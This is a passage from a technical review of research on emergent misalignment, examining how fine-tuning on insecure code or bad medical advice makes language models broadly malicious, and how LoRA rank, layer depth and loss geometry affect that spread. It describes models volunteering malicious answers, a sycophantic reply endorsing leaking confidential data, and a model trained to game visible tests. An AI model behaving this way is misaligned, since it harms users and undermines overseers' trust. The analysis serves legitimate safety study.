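Oddly, a broadly malicious model fits bad medical advice better than a model that is malicious only about medicine. Participants in a forum discussion of the early results suggested that this may be because a narrow model needs something like a gate to detect whether a prompt is medical before the bad behaviour starts. If the gate wrongly stayed closed on a medical training example, the model would assign a low probability to the bad answer, which cross-entropy penalises severely.

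The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. For example, a model might give the next token of a bad answer a probability of 0.9 when it is misbehaving and 0.01 when it is not.

| Model (invented numbers) | Probability of the bad token | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always misbehaves | 0.9 on every prompt | 0.105 |
| Gate is 95% confident on every medical prompt | 0.856 on every prompt | 0.156 |
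| Gate misses 5% of medical prompts | 0.9 on 95% of prompts, 0.01 on the rest | 0.330 |

A gate that misses one medical prompt in twenty triples the loss. Even a gate that never fails outright, but mixes the two behaviours according to its confidence, raises the loss by about half. Opening the gate on other subjects does not raise the loss, because the training set contains only medical prompts. The easiest way to keep the loss low is therefore to leave the gate always open, which is the same as having no gate.

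This remains a conjecture, and one participant doubted that the gate would fail often enough to matter. Language models recognise medical questions well, and a model could give bad advice whenever it was unsure whether a question was medical. It would then give some bad advice on borderline subjects, but this would not lead it to praise dictators. The arithmetic partly supports this doubt, since a gate that misses one prompt in a thousand raises the loss in the example by only 4%. A defender can reply that the gate has to be learned, and that an always-open gate works well while the learned one is still unreliable. If the conjecture is right, a narrow model should be less confident in its bad answers when the question looks less medical, but the participants had not tested this.

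Another objection is that models do learn to behave differently when a password or trigger appears in the prompt, as in the hidden-trigger task of Wang, Engels and colleagues. But training data for such behaviour normally includes prompts without the trigger, so a model that ignores the trigger is penalised. Training only on bad medical advice provides no such penalty for ignoring the subject. A password is also a fixed string, which is easier to detect than a subject. One participant reported from experience that passwords take more data and training time to learn than a change of personality does. Passwords therefore show that models can learn to gate a behaviour on a condition when the data require it, but not that they can do so without extra data or training. A gate based on subject may be harder still to learn, as the failure of data mixing suggests: the good advice on other subjects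 penalised models for ignoring the subject, and the misalignment still spread.

The steering vectors are a more serious problem for the conjecture. A steering vector adds the same amount on every prompt, so the narrow one contains no gate, and later layers must distinguish medical prompts from others. An unconditional vector was similarly enough in the hidden-trigger task. Yet the narrow steering vector was also less efficient and less robust than the broad one, and the difficulty of learning a gate within the update cannot explain that. The conjecture would instead need to assume that vectors which later layers act on only in medical contexts are rare or weak in their effect, and the arithmetic above gives no reason to expect this.

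### The first step and the shape of the loss surface

If the broad change is easier, it might be because the training gradient points towards it from the start. Nadaf's comparison of first optimiser steps, mentioned in the previous section, tests this. The first step of the optimiser Adam moves every trained weight by practically the same amount, up or down, so its direction depends only on the signs of the gradient:

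u = −sign(∇L)

Nadaf computed the cosine between u and the gradient of the margin, which is the direction in weight space that most quickly raises the model's preference for misaligned text. A positive cosine means the first step raises this preference.

| Direction in weight space | Average cosine with the margin gradient |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the same code, framed as educational | 0.0179 |
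| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on ordinary chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code with answers shuffled between requests | 0.0317 |
| Complete updates of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Ordinary chat scores high, and shuffling the answers, which destroys the task, gives the highest score of all. If a steep initial slope were enough to cause broad misalignment, ordinary chat would be more dangerous than insecure code. The complete updates of misaligned models have the lowest cosines of any non-random direction, though those models were trained on advice rather than code.

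Across groups of prompts, the first training step's effect on the margin correlates at about 0.8 with the change Nadaf measured after fine-tuning. But the first step on one dataset predicts the changes from the other dataset almost as well, so the measurement mostly identifies prompts on which the margin moves easily under any fine-tuning. The slope at the starting point therefore offers little support for the view that broad misalignment is the easier thing to learn from bad data in particular.

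The broad change might also be easy because nothing resists it. Some directions in weight space could be flat, so that a model can move far along them without altering its ordinary predictions. To look for one, Nadaf moved the weights a distance ε along a chosen direction and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on 64 passages of reference text. Near the starting point this divergence grows roughly as

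KL ≈ cε^β

An exponent β of 2 is the ordinary case, in which doubling the distance quadruples the divergence. A flat direction would have a larger exponent. Nadaf tested eight directions in weight space, built from the updates of three published misaligned models, and found an exponent of 2.001, compared with 2.002 for random directions. The fitting procedure correctly returned 4.00 on an artificial fourth-power curve, so it could have detected a flat direction.

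The eight directions have 6.92 times the total curvature of eight random directions, and most of it lies in a few of the eight. The divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a direction with 6.92 times the curvature of another produces the same change in predictions over 1/√6.92, or 38%, of the distance. This fits the finding that the broad solution has a large effect on pretraining text for its norm. On both measurements, the broad change seems easy because a small movement changes the output a lot.

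The steepness may not be specific to misalignment. Nadaf took the eight directions from fine-tuned models, and any fine-tuning may favour directions in which a small change has a large effect. Comparing them with directions from harmless fine-tuning would settle this, but he did not do so. He also did not measure how far these weight-space directions correspond to the persona subspace in the activations.

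### A theory of why training reaches sensitive directions

Steep directions play the central part in a theory of how fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a model's safety training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from an argument that such damage should be rare. They take the original model to be optimal at some behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of that behaviour is then approximately

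½ΔθᵀFΔθ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's probabilities on examples of the behaviour. If only d directions in the n-dimensional weight space have a large effect, they span a small sensitive subspace. On average, a fraction d/n of a random update's squared length lies in that subspace. With a thousand sensitive directions and 1.7 billion weights, the fraction is about 0.0000006, so a random update would do almost no harm.

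Real updates follow a gradient, and the gradient changes along the way. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, the weights after a short training time t have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + …

where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives. The first term can be perpendicular to the sensitive subspace while the second term points into it. For a simple case, take a model with two weights, x for the task and y for safety, and the fine-tuning loss −x − cxy. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient has no component along y, so the first step leaves y alone. Once x has grown, however, a change in y also lowers the loss. After a short time x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the loss of safety is ½hy², where h is the curvature, it grows as hc²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time then multiplies the damage by sixteen.

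Springer and colleagues generalise this into the Alignment Instability Condition. It requires that the behaviour depends on a few steep directions, that the initial gradient is nearly perpendicular to them, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the training path into them. When all three hold, they argue, the loss of safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

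The proof of the fourth-power law has a gap. The distance travelled is proportional to t, and the quadratic formula for the loss of safety may be off by as much as the cube of that distance. At small t, where the law is supposed to hold, a cubic error exceeds a fourth-power term, so the proven lower bound can fall below zero. The two-weight example avoids the problem only because its loss of safety is exactly quadratic. The bending follows from the expansion and does not depend on the fourth-power law.

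The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, on seven datasets and had a judge score their replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The Fisher matrix did have a few dominant directions. With full fine-tuning, the Llama model's score rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after training on maths problems, to 3.65 after bad medical advice and to 4.51 after openly harmful examples. An overlap score, calculated by inserting the finished weight change into the quadratic formula, mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but not for LoRA. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which the original Fisher matrix does not capture.

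They never measured the term that bends the path, because computing it for models of this size takes too much computing power. A high overlap score shows that an update ended up in the sensitive directions, but that could just as easily happen if the gradient had pointed there from the start. The results are also hard to reconcile with their claim that the damage is unavoidable. With LoRA, the Llama model scored 1.10 after training on maths problems or on dialogue summaries, which is slightly safer than the original.

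In principle the theory extends from safety to breadth, because nothing in the formula is specific to refusal. For example, fine-tuning on bad medical advice could damage a model's sensible cooking advice by the same bending. But the formula only measures how far the model departs from its old behaviour, not what replaces it. A model that complies with harmful requests has lost a restraint, whereas an emergently misaligned model volunteers malicious answers to harmless questions. The theory does not explain why departures on many subjects should all be malicious.

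The timing of the change in Nadaf's models does not obviously fit the theory either. The margin in favour of misaligned text had risen by an average of 37.4 natural-log units after 20 steps on insecure code, and by 39.5 after 375 steps. About 95% of the movement came in the first 5% of training, with no sign of acceleration afterwards. This does not refute the theory, because the acceleration could have occurred within those first 20 steps and the margin does not measure position in the Fisher subspace. But the first step already raises the margin thousands of times more directly than a random step would, which leaves less for the bending to explain.

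The content of the training data is another obstacle. In Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA experiments, secure and insecure code caused about the same erosion, but only insecure code caused noticeable misalignment. Curvature could explain the difference if insecure code bends the path more strongly into the relevant directions, but testing this requires computing a term that Springer and colleagues could not.

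## The view that the rank of the update decides

Soligo and colleagues compared broad and narrow updates of equal rank, so their results don't show whether rank itself affects breadth. Drake and Eberstadt claim that it does, at least for insecure code. On their account, a low-rank update has too little capacity for a dedicated circuit, meaning a set of weight changes that serves only the coding task. In what they call recruitment, training instead relies on the model's existing persona direction, which makes insecure code somewhat more likely. A high-rank update has enough capacity for a dedicated circuit, so the model's answers on other subjects change little.

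This view reverses the usual expectation that training more parameters changes a model more widely. It would also matter in practice, because LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, would be the riskier method.

### How a limit on rank could favour a shared direction

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose there are 100 kinds of coding request, all equally common, and each calls for a different flaw. The ideal update detects each kind separately and adds a different unit vector to the residual stream:

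uᵢ = 0.3p + 0.954qᵢ

Here p is the persona direction, which helps a little with every flaw, and each qᵢ is specific to one kind of flaw. The qᵢ are perpendicular to p and to each other. The ideal update then has rank 100, and we can calculate its best approximation at any lower rank.

| Rank (invented example) | Share of the ideal update captured | Share of the approximation that lies along p |
|---|---|---|
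| 1 | 10% | 91% |
| 32 | 38% | 24% |
| 64 | 67% | 13% |
| 100 | 100% | 9% |

Both shares are shares of squared length. The rank-one approximation lies almost entirely along p because p is the only thing the flaws have in common, even though it is a minor part of the change needed for any one flaw. This is the first half of Drake and Eberstadt's claim.

The second half of the view, that misalignment falls as rank rises, holds only if training at higher rank finds a different solution that no longer uses p. In the example, the amount written along p is the same at every rank, since 91% of 10 and 9% of 100 are both about 9. Extra rank adds flaw-specific vectors without removing the persona component, so the high-rank model would be about as misaligned as the low-rank one.

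### The rank ladder

Drake and Eberstadt tested the claim by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples at four LoRA ranks. They put adapters on every linear layer, so "rank one" means one direction per matrix. Each model then gave 800 answers to the eight standard questions. The last row of the table comes from their separate experiments with full fine-tuning.

| Update | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Insecure code, of all answers |
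|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | at most 1.6% | about 10% |

Models fine-tuned on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which the judge rarely counts as misaligned. The second column of figures excludes code answers, and the rate still falls at every step. For full fine-tuning, Drake and Eberstadt also used a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, which raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90% in the coding version of the model. At most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned, so the shift towards code had not hidden much misalignment.

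The contrast between the two ends is better supported than the trend across ranks. The low rate under full fine-tuning held in four training runs with different random seeds, and across learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and one to three epochs. The trend rests on one run per rank. With 800 answers each, sampling noise alone could nearly account for the drop from 7.4% to 5.1%, and runs also differ from each other. One LoRA run on insecure code from the same paper gave a single misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers (about 0.4%), as low as full fine-tuning. The fall from 10.4% to 1.3% is too large to be sampling noise, but one run per rank is too few to tell how much of it comes from chance variation in training.

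The scale of the update may also have changed with rank. Drake and Eberstadt use the rank-stabilised variant of LoRA, which multiplies the adapter's output by α/√r, and their standard setting is α = 64 at rank 32. If they kept α at 64 for every rank, the multiplier fell from 64 at rank one to 8 at rank 64. The rank-one model was also the least coherent of the four, with 79% coherent answers against 93% at rank 64, which would be consistent with a larger update.

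The evidence is weakest for the last column, which is meant to show that higher ranks learn the coding task better. The measure appears to be the share of the same 800 answers that consist of insecure code, so it rises when a model writes more code of any kind, as well as when its code becomes less secure. After full fine-tuning, the model trained on secure code scored 9.7% and the model trained on insecure code scored 10.8%. Their scores on a separate rating of code security, where higher is safer, also differed only modestly, at 37 and 32. We therefore know that full fine-tuning on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment in this model, but we have much less evidence that it built a circuit for writing insecure code.

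### Whether full fine-tuning is LoRA at high rank

Drake and Eberstadt reject the idea that full fine-tuning is just the highest-rank case, as it would be if only rank mattered. They point to the cosine between the activation shift and the persona direction, which was +0.17 at rank one, +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64, but −0.10 under full fine-tuning. Adding more unrelated changes would move this cosine towards zero, as in the example above, but would not make it negative.

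The cosines understate the change in one respect, because full fine-tuning moved the activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-one adapters did. In absolute units, the movement along the persona direction was +15.1 at rank one and −16.1 under full fine-tuning. The weights are consistent with this. LoRA updates on insecure code wrote 3.7 times as much along the persona direction as random updates of the same size. The ratio was 1.7 for LoRA on secure code and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either kind of code.

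Full fine-tuning on secure code gave almost the same negative cosine as full fine-tuning on insecure code, so something about full fine-tuning on code in general moves this model slightly away from the persona. The negative sign does not mean that the model learned to avoid the persona while learning to write insecure code.

There is independent evidence that the two methods change weights differently. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weight matrices of models before and after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks such as code, mathematics and text classification. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size:

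W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The vectors uᵢ are the matrix's main output directions, and σᵢ gives the strength of each. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions closely matched those of the original matrix. After LoRA, some of them had low cosine similarity with every original direction. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions and found that they cause some of the forgetting of earlier abilities. In a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the task by 0.1%.

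LoRA can add new directions to the weights and still borrow an existing direction in the activations, because "new" here only means unlike any individual original singular vector. A vector made from equal parts of 5120 perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.014 with each of them. An intruder dimension could therefore be the persona direction, or any other direction the model already uses that is spread over many singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues did not study misaligned models, so it is unknown whether the persona direction appears as an intruder dimension in them.

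Their results also give a reason to doubt that full fine-tuning is a separate case. In Llama 2 7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2048, the model fine-tuned on mathematics had none, and LoRA looked much like full fine-tuning. In those runs α grew in proportion to rank. When α was fixed at 8, intruder dimensions appeared at every rank. The highest rank Drake and Eberstadt tried was 64, in a model whose residual stream has 5120 dimensions. As they say, no rank they tried gives a negative cosine, but the cosine fell steadily as rank rose and might cross zero at a rank of a few hundred.

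### Tests of rival explanations

Full fine-tuning differs from LoRA in more than rank, and Drake and Eberstadt tried to rule out some of the other differences. One is the length of the update. A model that can move its weights a long way might reach a narrow solution that a model confined to short moves cannot. They therefore repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty on distance from the original weights θ₀:

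L = L_code + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Broad misalignment stayed low at every strength of the penalty, between 0.1% and 1.1%. The penalty clearly had an effect, because the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to 1.1% at the weakest setting and to zero at the two stronger ones. But a model that has stopped producing insecure code may have learned little from the data, so we would not expect it to be broadly misaligned. Only the weakest setting, with 0.75% broad misalignment, is informative, and it comes from a single run. The test makes update length a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

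Another possibility is that full fine-tuning activates the persona early in training and suppresses it later. Drake and Eberstadt evaluated the model at eight points in training and found at most 0.75% misaligned answers at any of them. That maximum came at the first point, step 11. Only 159 of the 800 answers at that step were code, which left plenty of prose in which misalignment could have appeared. The persona could still have been active briefly before step 11. In the four smaller models of *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, the activation shift under full fine-tuning reached its final size by step 10, though on different training data.

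The truncation test looks for a persona component hidden inside the finished update. Drake and Eberstadt decomposed ΔW into its singular pieces and kept only the R largest:

ΔW_R = Σᵢ₌₁ᴿ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

They then measured the activation shift that this reduced update causes. If the main part of the update pointed towards the persona and many small pieces cancelled it, the shift's cosine with the persona direction would be positive at low R. It was about −0.12 at R = 1 and −0.08 at R = 32, the same as for the whole update, while a rank-32 LoRA update gave +0.14 on the same texts. This is good evidence that full fine-tuning reached a different solution from LoRA, and that the LoRA solution is not simply the largest part of the full one. The matching test on behaviour was inconclusive because truncated updates gave up to 1.5% misaligned answers, but so did truncated updates from secure code.

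The remaining test asks why training would use the persona at all. Drake and Eberstadt added a small multiple s of the persona direction to the activations and measured how the loss on the insecure-code examples changed:

slope = dL/ds at s = 0

A negative slope means moving towards the persona makes the training examples more likely. In the original instruction-tuned model, the slope was −0.52 towards the persona and about zero in a random direction. After full fine-tuning, the slope towards the persona was about −0.004. The paper concludes that the persona is a useful shortcut at the start and that full fine-tuning makes it redundant by learning the task another way.

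The starting slope explains why a model might move towards the persona, but not why LoRA on secure code did not cause this move. The slope for secure code was −0.37, about 70% as steep as for insecure code. Much of the slope must therefore come from something that both kinds of code share, perhaps that neither looks like an assistant's usual prose. The slope also cannot explain why only one of LoRA and full fine-tuning takes the shortcut, because both start from the same model and therefore have the same starting slope. The explanation for that difference rests entirely on the argument about room.

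The final slope is weak evidence. Training stops improving when no available change lowers the loss much, so a small slope is unsurprising along any direction whose effect the weights can reproduce. A small slope is not guaranteed, though, since it stayed between about 0.11 and 0.15 in size after full fine-tuning on the three sets of bad advice. Comparing the slope after LoRA at each rank would be more useful. If low-rank updates lack the capacity to fit the code, then adding more of the persona should barely lower those models' loss, even though their loss on the code is still high.

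### Evidence that rank does not decide in general

The peak at rank one does not appear in smaller models. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. A rank-one update gives training no more room in these models than in the larger one, so a shortage of room is not enough to make training recruit the persona. Drake and Eberstadt reply that the persona is not a useful shortcut for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the starting slope on insecure code was +0.024. Their explanation is reasonable, but it implies that rank matters only when the model already has a useful shortcut.

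The training data can also matter more than rank. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice instead of insecure code, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1% after good medical advice. For the 7-billion-parameter model, about 24% of answers were misaligned after training on the bad advice. Turner and colleagues had also found broad misalignment after full fine-tuning on harmful text. So removing the limit on rank does not keep a change narrow when the examples are bad advice.

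When Drake and Eberstadt truncated the medical update, misalignment rose steadily towards its full level as they kept more of the update, so they describe the broad change as high-rank and distributed. But Turner and colleagues produced broad misalignment from bad advice in a smaller model with a single rank-one adapter. The same kind of behaviour can therefore come from an update concentrated in one direction or spread over hundreds, so the number of directions an update uses is a poor guide to the number the behaviour needs.

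Even with insecure code, full fine-tuning does not always give a narrow result. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it became broadly misaligned, whereas the same method and kind of data left Qwen2.5-32B at 0.3%.

Mukherjee and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence against a general effect of rank. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at eight ranks from 1 to 256, keeping α at twice the rank, and fitted a separate generalisation slope for each rank. On each of the five other subjects they tested, the slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. Unlike the results from the series of ranks tested on insecure code, these slopes account for how much each model learned in-domain.

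A slope difference of 0.13 is small. The highest in-domain rate that Mukherjee and colleagues observed was close to 98%, which is about 2.05 on the probit scale. At 98%, with equal intercepts, the slope difference changes the out-of-domain rate by 0.13 × 2.05, or about 0.27 on that scale. The drop from 10.4% to 0.3% in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments is about 1.5 on the same scale. The two groups used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but rank had a much smaller effect on medical advice. Mukherjee and colleagues found much larger differences when they changed which layers they trained.

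*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports that, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, activation shifts at LoRA ranks 4, 16 and 128 had cosines of at least 0.94 with one another. Shifts under full fine-tuning and LoRA had cosines of at least 0.91 on the new datasets that caused misalignment, with no sign of a reversal. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the shifts are measured along only seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking. In two of the four models, harmless training on mathematics gave nearly the same direction as bad medical advice. The full fine-tuning comparison also left out insecure code, the only dataset for which Drake and Eberstadt report a reversal.

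### The two-route account

Drake and Eberstadt accept most of these counterexamples and propose that a model can become broadly misaligned by two routes. In the recruitment route, the task is far from anything the model associates with misalignment, and the model adopts the persona because a low-rank update cannot easily encode the task separately. In the direct route, the task is already close to broad misalignment, so learning it produces broad misalignment whatever the update's capacity. On their account, the breadth of misalignment depends on both the task's distance from misalignment and the method's capacity.

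| Training data | Low-rank LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (far) | Broad: 10.4% at rank one | Narrow: 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice (near) | Broad, by prediction | Broad: about 22% |

They did not measure the predicted cell in their own 32-billion-parameter model, but LoRA models from other groups, such as Turner and colleagues' single rank-one adapter, support the prediction. The account also fits Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison of ranks, which used only medical advice as training data, because rank should make little difference when the task is close to misalignment. It fits GPT-4o if insecure code is closer to misalignment in that model than in Qwen2.5-32B, as Drake and Eberstadt hypothesise.

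Nobody can yet tell how far away a task is without first seeing what training on it does. Drake and Eberstadt tried a geometric measure of distance, but it barely separates medical advice from code, since the confidence interval for the gap between them ran from 0.0002 to 0.036. They rely instead on the loss slope after full fine-tuning, which is larger for the datasets that caused more misalignment. But that slope is measured after the training whose result it should predict. Until distance can be measured before training, any broad result under full fine-tuning can be explained by calling the task near, and any narrow result by calling it far. The account is a sensible summary of the experiments so far, but it has not yet yielded a prediction that could turn out wrong.

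It predicts that, at the same level of in-domain learning, broad misalignment should fall as rank rises for insecure code and stay about level for medical advice. Researchers could test this without measuring distance by combining the two existing designs. They would train on each dataset at ranks from 1 up to a few thousand and with full fine-tuning, using several seeds and learning rates at each rank and a fixed rule for setting α. They would measure in-domain learning by how insecure a model's code is on new programming requests, compared with a model trained on secure code. They would then compare breadth between runs that had learned equally well.

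The experiment would have to cover several model families. In Gemma 2 27B, training on insecure code raised the share of insecure code from about 10% to 21%, but broad misalignment was only 1.7%, against 0.5% in the control. If the curves for different ranks coincide once in-domain learning is equal, the original pattern across ranks probably reflected how much each model had learned, or the scale of its update. If the curves separate for insecure code in several families, rank has a real effect on breadth for that kind of task. If they separate only in Qwen2.5-32B, the cause is something particular to that model.

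## The view that the layers updated decide

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the spread of bad medical advice depended much more on which layers they trained than on the rank of the update. On this view, updates to the first few layers have wide effects, while the effects of updates to the last few layers stay closer to the training subject.

The evidence comes mainly from their experiments on five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B. Falcon Mamba carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention as a transformer does. The researchers trained two behaviours. Unsafe advice was learned from bad answers about medicine or extreme sports, and sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user believes, was learned from legal or medical questions. In one legal example, a user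 thinks he should respond to a cease-and-desist letter by sending the competitor all his company's confidential information, and the model tells him he is absolutely right.

### One line for many training runs

The researchers varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². On the largest model they also varied the amount of data, the number of epochs, the batch size and the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. When training could change every layer, runs from all five models fell close to a single line for each pair of subjects. R² was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in the main analysis, ten for unsafe advice and four for sycophancy.

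Most of these settings therefore move a model along the line without changing its slope. Across the weight-decay settings, for example, the slope for any one pair of subjects varied by at most 0.13, the same as the largest difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Lowering the learning rate to limit the spread of a behaviour will mostly produce a model that has learned less of the behaviour.

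*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that stopping training early eliminates emergent misalignment and keeps 93% of task performance on average. Moving down a line can lower the in-domain rate less than the out-of-domain rate. With a slope of 0.63 and the intercept of −1 assumed earlier, cutting the in-domain rate from 98% to 91% cuts the out-of-domain rate from about 62% to 44%, which is far from eliminating it.

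The two papers probably reach different results because they measure different things. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the main task. Mukherjee and colleagues count unsafe answers on two fairly similar subjects, which leaves less time to stop training after the model learns the task and before unsafe answers appear. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment was harder to separate from the task when the two were closer in subject. After medical fine-tuning, early stopping prevented a spread to untruthfulness in only 67% of cases.

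### Changing the layers changes the slope

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the effect of depth by training three consecutive layers at a time, at different positions in the network, with the rest frozen. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the bottom three are layers 0 to 2 and the top three are layers 45 to 47. Each run trains the same number of layers, so the amount of the network being trained cannot explain the differences between positions.

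The slopes given earlier for spread from medical to do-it-yourself advice, 0.63 and 0.37, follow the usual order. The top three layers had the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe advice when the researchers pooled the models, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. Across the groups in between, the slope generally fell as depth increased. In all ten pairs, training only the top three layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave a lower slope than training every layer, with a median difference of 0.28.

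Training only the earliest layers can produce more spread than training the whole model. For OLMo, the slope from medical to sports advice was 1.15 with the bottom three layers, 0.82 with every layer and 0.69 with the top three. This may be because some of the learning in full training happens in later layers, where it spreads less. In the smaller Qwen model, however, the slope from medical to cybersecurity advice was about 0.77 both for the bottom three layers and for the whole model.

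The researchers found the same pattern in an ordinary skill. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. They scored answers by word overlap with reference answers, so the result does not depend on a judge model. The slope again fell almost continuously with depth. Training only late layers would therefore probably limit the spread of useful skills as well as harmful behaviour.

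### Runs with equal in-domain rates

A lower slope alone does not guarantee less spread, so the researchers also compared individual runs. They paired bottom-layer runs with top-layer runs of the same model when their in-domain rates were within two percentage points. The training settings also had to match, except for the learning rate. This gave 1,450 comparisons of out-of-domain rates.

| In-domain rate | Comparisons | Top-layer run spread less | Median difference, top minus bottom |
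|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,450 | 63.2% | −1.95 points |
| At least 50% in both runs | 376 | 94.4% | −28.23 points |

By subtraction, the top-layer run spread less in only about 52% of the other 1,074 comparisons. The choice of layers therefore makes a large difference once a model has learned the behaviour well, but little consistent difference before that. Two crossing lines would produce roughly this pattern. This also limits the use of late-layer training as a safeguard, because a model that has learned only a little bad behaviour may spread it just as far when only its late layers are updated.

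The number of comparisons overstates the amount of independent evidence. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supplied 1,112 of them, and each pair of runs counts once for every subject on which both were tested. Still, for each of the five models, the top-layer runs spread less in more than half of the comparisons, from 58.7% for Falcon Mamba to 76.8% for the smaller Qwen.

Under all three judging set-ups, the slope was also steeper for the bottom layers (0.63 to 0.79) than for the top layers (0.37 to 0.55). The top-layer lines fitted less well, with R² between 0.67 and 0.86.

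### Where the pattern fails

Whether the researchers trained the bottom or the top layers, the model was about as sycophantic on other subjects as on the training subject. They suggest that sycophancy generalises so easily that the model treats every subject as in-domain. The format of the data might also contribute. In the published examples from both the legal and the medical set, users give their name and then state what they believe, so the model may respond to that wording whatever the subject. The experiments do not test either explanation.

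The shared line also has exceptions. For spread from sports to medical advice, OLMo's slope was 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. The researchers also fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means predicting no better than the fifth model's own average. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 7 of 50 tests scored below zero. One line therefore describes these five models well, but relying on it for a sixth without some new measurements would be risky.

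Nobody in these experiments trained selected layers on insecure code or asked the resulting models the general questions used to detect emergent misalignment, so the effect of layer depth on emergent misalignment is unknown.

Depth also cannot be the only influence on breadth. Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA and full fine-tuning runs both changed every layer but differed in breadth, and Soligo and colleagues' broad and narrow solutions were at the same layer. The choice of layers to train seems to affect how far a behaviour spreads under ordinary training, but other constraints on the update can override this effect.

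### Steering and patching work best in the middle

Mukherjee and colleagues steered the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a separate difference-of-means vector for each layer. Steering at a middle layer produced the most unsafe advice, while steering at early or late layers often produced little. If early updates spread furthest, we might instead expect early layers to be the best place to steer a model towards broad misbehaviour. The slopes showed no consistent trend with depth, though they were noisy, especially at layers where steering had too little effect to fit a reliable line.

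Vetter and colleagues similarly found that all the sparse-autoencoder features that induced misalignment were in middle layers. Earlier layers mostly had features for the structure of the prompt, and later ones had features for the structure of the output. But the researchers examined only two or three layers per model, none close to the first or last, and did most of their steering at the middle ones. Their results are consistent with the steering experiment but add little evidence about the first and last layers.

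Another method, activation patching, replaces some of a model's activations with those of another model to test whether the behaviour changes. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model they had fine-tuned to write code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They restored the original model's residual stream at one layer at a time, either over the system prompt or over the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Restoring a layer from 0 to 8 or from 20 to 35 left the behaviour intact, but restoring one from about 11 to 19 reduced it. In one model, patching the opening tokens at layer 16 lowered the rate of cheating from 72% to 46%, so most of the behaviour remained.

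The token position mattered as well as the layer. A behaviour that stayed tied to the system prompt used in training depended more on activations over that prompt, while one that spread to other system prompts depended more on activations over the opening tokens, which are the same in every conversation. Spread across system prompts is a different kind of breadth from spread across subjects, but the result suggests that layer depth only partly describes where an update acts.

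Signs of the behaviour also appear outside the middle layers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares prompts by their activations in the original model. The further a prompt is from the training examples, the less likely the fine-tuned model is to answer it badly, and this relationship holds at many layers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traces the misaligned direction to particular attention heads. Neither result identifies which weights training had to change.

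### Why early updates could spread further

These results are compatible because a behaviour may be easiest to detect or induce at a different layer from the one that training changed to produce it. The effects of a change to an early layer pass through every later layer, so the change can take effect in the middle of the network.

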